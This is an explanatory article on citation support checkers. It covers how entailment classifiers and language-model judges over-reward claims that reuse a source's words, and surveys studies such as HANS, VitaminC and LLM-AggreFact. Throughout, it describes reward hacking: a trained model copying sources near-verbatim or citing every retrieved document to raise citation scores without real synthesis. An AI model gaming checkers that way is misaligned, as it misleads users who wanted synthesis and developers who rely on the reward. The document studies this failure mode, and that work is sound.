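# Word overlap in checking whether sources support claims, and the incentive it gives AI writers to copy

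## How support is checked and why copying can pay

Many AI systems now answer a question by searching for documents and then writing a text that cites them. The citations are useful only if the documents support the sentences that cite them, and people can check only a small sample by hand. Developers therefore rely on support checkers, automatic systems that decide whether a source supports a claim. They use the verdicts to evaluate their systems and to train them, as part of the reward that influences what a model writes.

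Many checkers respond to word overlap as well as meaning. Word overlap is the degree to which a claim reuses the words or word sequences of its source. As a result, these checkers pass too many false claims that keep the source's words and reject too many correct claims that change them. A model trained on their verdicts can earn reward by near-verbatim copying, which means reproducing source sentences with few or no changes and without marking them as quotations. Its users may have wanted synthesis instead, a conclusion in new words that draws on several passages or sources.

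Take an invented source sentence:

> The lake was safe for swimming in early July because heavy rain had flushed out the algae.

Four claims cite it.

- **The copy:** "The lake was safe for swimming in early July." The source supports it.
- **The rewording:** "Downpours had cleared the algae, so people could bathe safely." The source supports this too.
- **The negated copy:** "The lake was not safe for swimming in early July." The source contradicts it.
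- **The false rewording:** "Downpours had worsened the algae, so bathing became a hazard." The source contradicts it.

A checker that tracked meaning would pass a claim copied from the source and an accurate rewording of it, while one that tracked only wording would pass the copy and a negated version of the copy. Both would pass the copy and reject a false rewording, so testing them on only those two kinds of claim would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires accurate rewordings and negated copies.

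### What a support checker does

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) defines the task as a function that takes a document and a claim and returns 1 if the document supports all the information in the claim, and 0 otherwise. One wrong name or date should therefore make an otherwise accurate sentence fail. Some checkers first produce a score, then turn it into a verdict using a cut-off, often 0.5. If the document is too long for the checker's input, the software cuts it into chunks, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. A claim that combines a fact from the first page with one from the last can then fail on every chunk even though the whole document supports it, which puts synthesis at a disadvantage regardless of wording.

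There are two kinds of checker. One is the entailment classifier, a model trained to predict whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Here the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The classifier learns its standard of support from labelled pairs of texts, and users cannot change it with instructions.

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade a claim or a report, so part of its standard can be read in the prompt. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The judge rates the source as relevant, because the page covers Taylor series, but as not supporting the claim, because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. A single word makes the claim wrong, as "not"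 does in the negated copy.

A prompt's standard for support can also include a preference for overlap. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a judge prompt that describes full support partly with the line "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." A judge that took this line literally would mark down the rewording about the lake. But the same entry accepts statements that the snippet merely supports, so the line's effect on verdicts is uncertain.

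The choice of checker can greatly change the result. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search product Reddit Answers, ran an entailment classifier called MiniCheck and a language-model judge on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the judge marked 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked by both. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for comments that the answers quoted and 0.09 for evidence that the system retrieved but did not show. The audit had no true labels for these claims, so it could not determine which checker was more accurate.

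### From verdicts to a reward

Two scores summarise the verdicts on a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both for human raters in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In one of their examples, an answer has three statements. The first has three citations, two of which support it, and the other two statements have none, so recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3.

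*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses an entailment classifier to check whether sources support claims. For recall, the software joins all the passages that a statement cites into one premise, and the statement scores 1 if the classifier labels it as entailed by that premise. For precision, the software looks for irrelevant citations. If a statement cites passages A, B and C, which together support it, A counts as irrelevant when A alone does not support the statement and B and C still do without A.

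Gao and colleagues then tried two ways of cheating. In one, they submitted the top search result as the answer and cited that same result. In the other, they submitted only its first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. The cheating showed up only in their benchmark's other measures, because the whole passage was unnaturally long for an answer and the two sentences left out too much of what the question asked for.

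Training uses such scores as a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. The checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Citation scores are usually only part of the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* calculates its citation reward by giving a weight of 0.6 to an F1 score for content (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and 0.4 to the structure of the citations.

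Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. An agent rewarded for its citations can do this by citing every document it has retrieved, to try to include the necessary ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a penalty for irrelevant citations to prevent this. An agent can also copy retrieved text verbatim to maximise citation precision, which *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of reward hacking.

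### Measuring word overlap

Three measures define copying precisely. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two of them to describe how news summaries borrow from articles, and later researchers used them as controls on faithfulness scores. The procedure goes through the claim from left to right. At each word, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the source, marks that run as a fragment, and moves on to the word after it. A single shared word counts as a fragment of length one, and a word with no match counts as new.

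Coverage is the share of the claim's words that lie in fragments:

coverage = (sum of fragment lengths) ÷ (number of words in the claim)

Density squares the lengths before adding them, so that one long run weighs more than the same words in scattered pieces:

density = (sum of squared fragment lengths) ÷ (number of words in the claim)

In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

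The third measure, ROUGE-2 precision, is the fraction of the claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source.

For the claims about the lake, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the values are:

| Claim | Does the source support it? | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Rewording | Yes | 1, 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
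| Negated copy | No | 3, 6 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
| False rewording | No | 1, 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

The word "not" splits a nine-word fragment into fragments of three and six words, which halves the density but lowers the coverage by only a tenth. The rewording and the false rewording score the same on all three measures because each shares only "had" and "the algae" with the source.

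In *A Context-theoretic Framework for Compositionality in Distributional Semantics*, Clarke (2011) describes the simplest approach to entailment as calculating the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the text. In this example, any cut-off low enough to pass the correct rewording would also pass both false claims.

### Why overlap is a clue and also a shortcut

Overlap is some evidence of support, because a sentence copied whole from a source is usually supported by it, while any change of wording can introduce an error. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training summaries into four groups by coverage and trained one summarizer on each group. Human annotators then judged the resulting summaries of 200 articles. On a set of news headlines, average coverage rose from 50% for the summarizer that reworded most to 87% for the one that copied most,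 and the faithfulness rating rose from 72% to 89%. On how-to articles, coverage rose only from 81% to 90%, yet faithfulness rose from 68% to 91%. Copying may not explain all of the faithfulness gain on how-to articles, because the four groups of training summaries could have differed in other ways too. Still, a checker that used only overlap would do better than chance on material like this.

The same clue fails when the claims change. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define a spurious correlate as an attribute that correlates with human judgments on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. Density, which measures the length of copied fragments, fits this definition. They compared human ratings of 16 summarization systems with two learned metrics, FactCC and DAE, and both metrics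 correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, while DAE's was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings.

Faithful summaries tend to copy more, so correlations of this kind do not prove that a metric uses overlap. Durmus and colleagues found stronger evidence when they had the metrics rank pairs of systems. DAE ranked 80% of all pairs correctly, and density alone ranked 81% correctly. Among systems that reworded heavily and stayed faithful, DAE fell to 38% and density to 40%. These systems barely differ in overlap, so a metric that depended on overlap would have little basis for ranking them.

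Word overlap is also a limited guide to finding the right passage for a statement. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares a language model with BM25, a search formula that ranks passages by shared words, on 1,375 answers about scientific papers. Where answer and passage shared many words, both methods put the right passage first 89% of the time. In the quarter of answers with the least overlap, the language model did so 53% of the time and BM25 30%. Judging whether a passage supports the claim is harder than finding it. As the paper points out, supporting and contradicting passages both contain the claim's vocabulary. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, accordingly uses overlap scores only as a secondary diagnostic, to spot outright copying or empty evidence, and not to rank systems by faithfulness.

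FactCC and DAE are early checkers, but Godbole and Jia found that five later ones, including GPT-4 Turbo, tend to pass unsupported claims that have high word overlap with the source and reject supported claims that have low overlap.

### Two reasons why copying pays

A policy that copies can therefore gain in two ways. The source supports more of its claims, and a checker biased toward word overlap is more likely to pass its claims whether or not the source supports them. These two effects can be separated with simple arithmetic.

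Let s be the share of claims that the source truly supports. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the checker passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Then

P(pass) = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

The first term counts supported claims that pass, and the second counts unsupported claims that pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent expression for any imperfect judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it in the form used here. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Its pass rate overstates a system's true accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

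Now let the two rates differ between copied and reworded claims. The values of s, TPR and TNR below are invented for illustration.

| | Copied claims | Reworded claims |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| TNR | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Supported and passed | 0.9025 | 0.6375 |
| Unsupported and passed | 0.0250 | 0.0225 |
| Pass rate | 0.9275 | 0.6600 |

Copying raises the pass rate by 0.2675. If the checker had the same TPR (0.75) and TNR (0.85) on copied claims as on reworded ones, copied claims would pass at a rate of 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.72. Better support therefore accounts for the rise from 0.66 to 0.72, a gain of 0.06, and the checker's bias accounts for the remaining 0.2075.

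The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Scoring the reworded claims at the copied claims' rates instead would attribute 0.045 of the gain to better support and 0.2225 to bias. Either way, bias accounts for roughly four fifths of the gain.

Most of the biased part comes from the difference in TPR, which contributes 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of the 0.2075. The difference in TNR contributes only 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175. False copies pass far too easily in this example, but there are few of them. The policy is pushed towards copying mainly because correct rewordings are rejected. Even a policy that never wrote a false claim would gain 0.20 per claim by switching from its own words to the source's.

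How much of this is reward hacking depends on the intended task. If the task is only to write sentences that the source supports, the 0.06 reflects real improvement but the 0.2075 does not. If the task is synthesis, a policy can receive both amounts of reward while getting worse at what its users wanted.

The training algorithm receives only the total, and the usual summary of a checker's quality does not reveal the problem either. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and their confidence intervals all overlapped. But the judges differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones, and training would reinforce that direction of error. The study did not break the errors down by word overlap, which the split above requires.

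A single overall correction does not help either. Lee and colleagues recover the true share of good answers by solving the formula for s, which gives s = (P(pass) + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1). Suppose a developer measures TPR and TNR on reworded claims, trains the policy, and applies the correction after the policy has switched to copying. With the invented numbers, the estimated share of supported claims is (0.9275 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or about 130%, which is impossible.

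## Entailment classifiers and sentences built from the same words

A test can show whether a classifier relies on word overlap by keeping the overlap at its maximum and varying only whether the claim follows from the source. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced such a test, called HANS. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

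### Three shortcuts

HANS targets three heuristics, rules of thumb that often give the right answer without any grasp of the sentence's meaning.

- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced."
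- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept."

No measure of overlap can detect the second of these errors. "The lawyer danced" has a coverage of 1.0, a ROUGE-2 precision of 1.0 and a density of 3.0, the highest values possible for a three-word claim. The swapped sentence about the doctors also has a coverage of 1.0. Its density is only 1.8 because the swap breaks it into fragments of two, two and one words, but an accurate rewording would also break it up.

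McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates. For each heuristic they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns that could plausibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs. Otherwise a classifier could reject a swapped sentence such as "The book read the student" just for being absurd.

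They tested four classifiers trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 labelled training pairs. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT had first been trained on a large body of unlabelled text. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, all four were right at least 93% of the time. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs and on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

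| Classifier | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% on HANS. If used to check support, these classifiers would have had a true positive rate near 1 and a true negative rate near 0 on claims made from the source's own words. BERT was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that swapped subject and object.

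The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it did not (77%), so their mistakes do not seem to come from an overlap heuristic.

### Where the shortcut comes from

The training data contained few examples that would teach the classifiers not to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In 2,158 of them the premise entails the hypothesis, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts, and in 261 it does not. For the subsequence heuristic the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent heuristic 1,004 and 58. The 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the training set, so getting them all wrong barely lowers a classifier's training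 accuracy.

Even those 261 pairs may not count against the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A classifier can fit those 133 with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation. It may also learn a cruder version, treating the word "not" itself as a sign of contradiction, because "not" appears often in the contradictions in standard training sets.

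In the earlier example about the lake, a classifier with the cruder shortcut would correctly reject the negated copy, but it would also reject "The lake was not dangerous for swimming", which keeps the original meaning. Rejecting a claim with an added "not" is therefore weak evidence that a checker understands negation.

Entailment pairs can share more words than other pairs even when nobody writes the sentences for the dataset. For MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write something that follows from it. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, instead used software to pair similar sentences from existing text, and people only labelled the pairs. They measured overlap as the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct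 words across the pair. In a sample of MNLI's training pairs, overlap averaged 25% for entailment, 17% for contradiction and 15% for neutral pairs, where the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. In the automatically paired news sentences, the averages were 47%, 22% and 23%.

So removing the writers made overlap a stronger clue. The software's search for similar sentences probably raised the figures, but the software had no part in choosing the labels. Much of the link between overlap and entailment seems to come from language itself, so the link is hard to remove from a dataset.

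Newer datasets have the same problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment dataset about Southeast Asian culture, includes a baseline that uses only word overlap. It labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the least as neutral. Its F1 score was 57% on the unfiltered data, and filtering lowered that to 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard one.

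### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measure reliance on overlap as a model's accuracy on pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer minus its accuracy on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong one. This gap is 100 for a classifier that always follows the heuristic. They trained two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on MNLI, then tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Each figure below is the median of six runs.

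| Model | Passes through the training data | MNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
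| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

(The paper prints 4.2 for the last gap, but its two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

Larger models and longer training both shrink the gap. MNLI accuracy, the usual test, barely reflects this change. It varies by less than six points across the table, while accuracy on the hard pairs ranges from 3.6% to 92.4%.

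A smaller gap does not always mean a better classifier. After six passes, BERT-base had a gap of only 18.5, but its average accuracy over the two halves was about 53%, up from about 50% after one pass. It no longer accepted nearly everything, but it had not learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-large, which averaged 96%, had learned the difference.

The lower of the two accuracies is a safer summary. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) use this idea on yes/no questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* and call the result a competence floor. In the table, the lower accuracy is 43.5 for BERT-base after six passes, which is still worse than guessing, and 92.4 for RoBERTa-large.

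Bandel and colleagues suggest that size helps, even when the training pairs are the same, because larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the few hundred MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic. Before any training on MNLI, the larger versions had 15% to 33% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on improbable sentences, but only 4% to 8% lower on probable ones. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not look at overlap in this experiment.

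Larger models and longer training helped much less on PAWS, another word-swap test, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six training passes through question pairs from the website Quora, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94.8% of the true paraphrases but only 23.9% of the pairs that differed in meaning. The best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 93.7% and 42.0%.

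### Training on contrasting evidence

If the training data cause the shortcut, different data should remove it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained their classifiers. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%, so the model could learn the task when given suitable training data.

BERT may have learned little more than the templates, however. In a further experiment, the researchers left some templates out of the added data, including the one for true passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors." BERT then got every true passive wrong, probably because the passives still in its training data were all false and it had learned to reject passives in general. On a separate dataset, the retrained model's accuracy on false hypotheses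 rose from 28% to 73% for short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Real text is more varied than templates. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, searched Wikipedia's edit history for edits that changed a fact, which gave them pairs of nearly identical sentences. For each edit, where possible, annotators wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds.

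One edit updated the worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old version supports the first claim, that sales are below 5 million, and the new version supports the second, that they are above 5 million. Neither claim repeats a sales figure from the source, and both share about as many words with the old version as with the new. A checker therefore has to compare the numbers, because counting shared words can't show which version supports which claim.

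The annotators were told to avoid copying exact phrases and values when they could, so that supported claims would not have much more overlap than refuted ones. The dataset, VitaminC, has 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence from real edits. Another 163,180 pairs come from edits that annotators made up, starting from claims in FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset that also uses Wikipedia.

Schuster and colleagues then trained the same classifier, ALBERT-xlarge, on different mixtures of training data. The second column below gives the share of FEVER claims on which the classifier changed its verdict when the evidence was changed to contradict the earlier version. The other columns give accuracy. The adversarial claims come from a contest to write claims that classifiers trained on FEVER would get wrong.

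| Training data | Verdict changed with the evidence | Real Wikipedia edits | Adversarial claims | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 64.6% | 58.6% | 72.6% | 96.5% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 70.4% | 61.2% | 70.0% | 96.8% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 90.9% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 96.1% |

The classifier trained on FEVER alone scored 96.5% on FEVER's own test but kept its verdict on about a third of claims after the evidence was changed to point the other way. Adding MNLI, which has no such paired evidence, helped little. When Schuster and colleagues held the training set at 100,000 examples and raised VitaminC's share of it, accuracy on the adversarial claims rose steadily, so the amount of data does not explain the gain from VitaminC.

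On ANLI, a three-label set of pairs that crowdworkers wrote to fool strong models, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%. The type of contrast in the training data also matters. A classifier trained on PAWS, which uses swapped words, reached an F1 score of 93% on PAWS but only 60% at spotting which Wikipedia edits changed a fact. On that task, measuring how much text had changed scored 64%, and a classifier trained on VitaminC's own edits scored 83%. Swapping words is an easy way to make contrasting pairs, but it seems to prepare a classifier poorly for the errors found in real text.

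### Current models on overlap and negation

Large language models no longer show the near-total failure seen in 2019. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on HANS with a short instruction and no examples. GPT-4o scored 82%, far above guessing but below the linguists' 97%. ChatGPT-3.5 had scored 75% in earlier work.

GPT-4o still seems to make some of the same mistakes as earlier classifiers, accepting false hypotheses that reuse the premise's words. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model rejected 1,759 more HANS pairs and its accuracy rose five points to 87%. That gain is about 1,500 of the 30,000 pairs, so most of the extra rejections were probably correct, and GPT-4o had previously been accepting those false hypotheses. The diagrams made the model stricter, which helped on HANS but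 cut its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%, because there it rejected many true hypotheses as well.

Models are unlikely to have improved by memorising the test. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, trained two models of their own and found almost no HANS text in the training data. They also tested Llama and Mistral base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. These did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, and the larger models did best.

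Small models and classifiers trained in the old way still fail on HANS. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, scored 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). When Min and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI, it labelled 95% of HANS pairs as entailment. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts and training against them, reports 10% accuracy for ordinary BERT on the false lexical overlap pairs. The method raised this to 54% on average, with wide variation between runs. A developer who picks a small classifier as a cheap support checker could still get the behaviour that HANS exposed in 2019, unless the classifier's training data included contrasting pairs.

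How well 2026 models handle negation depends heavily on the task. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of rules such as "e holds if f does not" and "f holds if e does not", then asked whether a statement holds. These two rules allow two consistent outcomes, one with e and one with f, so the answer for e is yes if one possible outcome is enough and no if every outcome must agree. The prompt specified which reading of "not" to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Models that can follow chains of negations like these are unlikely to misread a sentence because its subject and object have been swapped.

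Yet Claude Sonnet 5 did badly on questions that look much easier. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any other city would be correct. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48%. In the other cases they repeated the original answer, which was now wrong. Yoon and colleagues could measure confidence in the open models, and these repeated their first answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher.

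Bao and colleagues used abstract statements, which a model could not have learned as true or false in training, and told it exactly how to interpret "not." In the test by Yoon and colleagues, the model could default to a familiar answer, and the question was so odd that the model may sometimes have treated the "not" as a mistake. Checking support is closer to the first test, since the judge gets a source, a claim and a definition of support. But a claim can also concern something the model learned in training, so the results of Yoon and colleagues are a reason to include familiar facts when testing a judge with negated claims.

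The wording of the judge's question can also matter. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 mostly open models whether one statement follows from another, for example whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" be there. Only 9 models had a competence floor above chance, and most of the others leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Replacing "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that" changed accuracy by up to 64 points. Part of that change may be reasonable, because in everyday English someone who asks "Is it not correct that...?" expects a yes.

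None of these tests can reveal a checker that rejects accurate rewordings. HANS can reveal one that accepts false copies, but it contains only claims made from the source's own words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) has some evidence on rewordings. In its entailment tests, which included the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, accuracy tended to be lower where premise and hypothesis had less wording in common. Those pairs also tended to be longer, so length may explain some of the drop.

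## Attribution checkers at high and low word overlap

Real summaries and answers contain both accurate rewordings and false claims that reuse the source's wording. After people label these claims as supported or unsupported, researchers can count how often a checker wrongly accepts unsupported claims and how often it wrongly rejects supported ones at each level of word overlap.

### Density compared with trained checkers

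Durmus and colleagues found that, across summaries from 16 systems, density correlated with human faithfulness ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC, even though DAE and FactCC are checkers trained to detect unfaithful summaries.

Durmus and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations where each reply drew on a Wikipedia passage. MNLI+Adv, an entailment classifier built to check such replies, correlated at 0.37 with human judgments of support and at 0.51 with density. Both density and coverage correlated significantly more strongly with the human judgments than the classifier did.

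### Five checkers at five levels of overlap

Godbole and Jia tested stronger checkers on more varied text. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims are single sentences from summaries or chatbot answers. The checkers were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models, the largest of which, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, has seven billion parameters.

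They sorted the datasets into five groups by task and divided the claims in each group into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision percentile, so "high overlap" means high for that task. They measured the true positive and true negative rates in each bin.

As overlap rose, the checkers missed more of the unsupported claims. The trend was strongest in summarization and long-form question answering, where they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. All five checkers also rejected more of the supported claims as overlap fell. Godbole and Jia warn that such checkers may penalize a system for avoiding verbatim copying and for drawing valid conclusions.

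The table gives the rates of the two best checkers for each task group across all levels of overlap. Each rate is an average over the group's datasets, calculated from the error rates that Godbole and Jia list.

| Task group | GPT-4 Turbo: true positive rate | GPT-4 Turbo: true negative rate | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: true positive rate | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
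| Summarization (6 datasets) | 91% | 58% | 89% | 57% |
| Chatbot answers (3) | 87% | 74% | 83% | 80% |
| Wikipedia sentences (1) | 85% | 74% | 84% | 86% |
| Long-form question answering (3) | 82% | 66% | 75% | 73% |
| Text written from structured data (1) | 93% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

In long-form question answering, these checkers caught roughly 70% of unsupported claims overall, compared with about half at high overlap. The comparison is rough because only the overall averages weight each dataset equally. In summarization, the checkers caught fewer than 60% of unsupported claims across all levels of overlap.

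### How balanced accuracy hides the pattern

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. When most claims are supported, a checker can get high plain accuracy by passing every claim, but it can't get high balanced accuracy that way. Two checkers can still have the same balanced accuracy when one mostly errs by passing unsupported claims and the other by rejecting supported ones.

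On ExpertQA, one of the long-form question answering datasets, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 53% and rejected 67%. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but if they were used to train a policy, GPT-4 Turbo would reward many more unsupported claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would withhold rewards for many more supported ones.

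Averaging can hide an overlap bias within a single checker too. Suppose a checker has a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 50% on copied claims, and rates of 60% and 85% on reworded claims. Its balanced accuracy is 72.5% on both, so even a developer who calculated it separately for copied and reworded claims would see no difference, although the checker's error rates on the two are very different.

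The checkers' labels also differed on individual claims. Godbole and Jia took the claims that either GPT-4 Turbo or Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B labeled unsupported and calculated the share that both did. The share was below 50% on five of 14 datasets, which were the original 11 with one split into four.

These differences also affect the scores of whole systems. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and the MiniCheck model built on RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%. But where human annotators marked 19% of one system's claims as unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo marked 6% and the MiniCheck model marked 31%.

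*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* found a similar trade-off on 208 scientific claims with human labels. AttrScore, a three-billion-parameter checker, passed 90% of supported claims and rejected 54% of unsupported ones, while GPT-4o passed 46% and rejected 92%. Their balanced accuracies were close, at 72% and 69%, and they were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones, so most of the difference comes from their different cut-offs. On one set of AI-written answers, five checkers called between about 3% and about 18% of citations unsupported, depending on the checker.

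Moving the cut-off can correct a checker's overall pass rate. Godbole and Jia adjusted the cut-off for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B using one system's labelled claims, then used the checker to estimate how many claims from five other systems were unsupported. On one question-answering dataset, the average error in these estimates fell from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. When they instead chose the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, the error was 20.2 points.

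However, a new cut-off would apply to both copied and reworded claims. Lowering it would make the checker accept some accurate rewordings it now rejects, but also more false claims that copy the source's wording, which already pass too easily.

Godbole and Jia also tried correcting the overall error rate with a formula that uses the checker's measured rates, similar to the one Lee and colleagues describe. This worked badly when the labelled claims included too few unsupported ones to reliably estimate how often the checker catches them. On news summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo, where less than 1% of claims were unsupported, the correction raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

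### Claims that join distant parts of a document

To measure how much chunking penalises synthesis, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents in chunks of about 500 words. The checker, claims and labels stayed the same, so the chunking must have caused any change in the verdicts.

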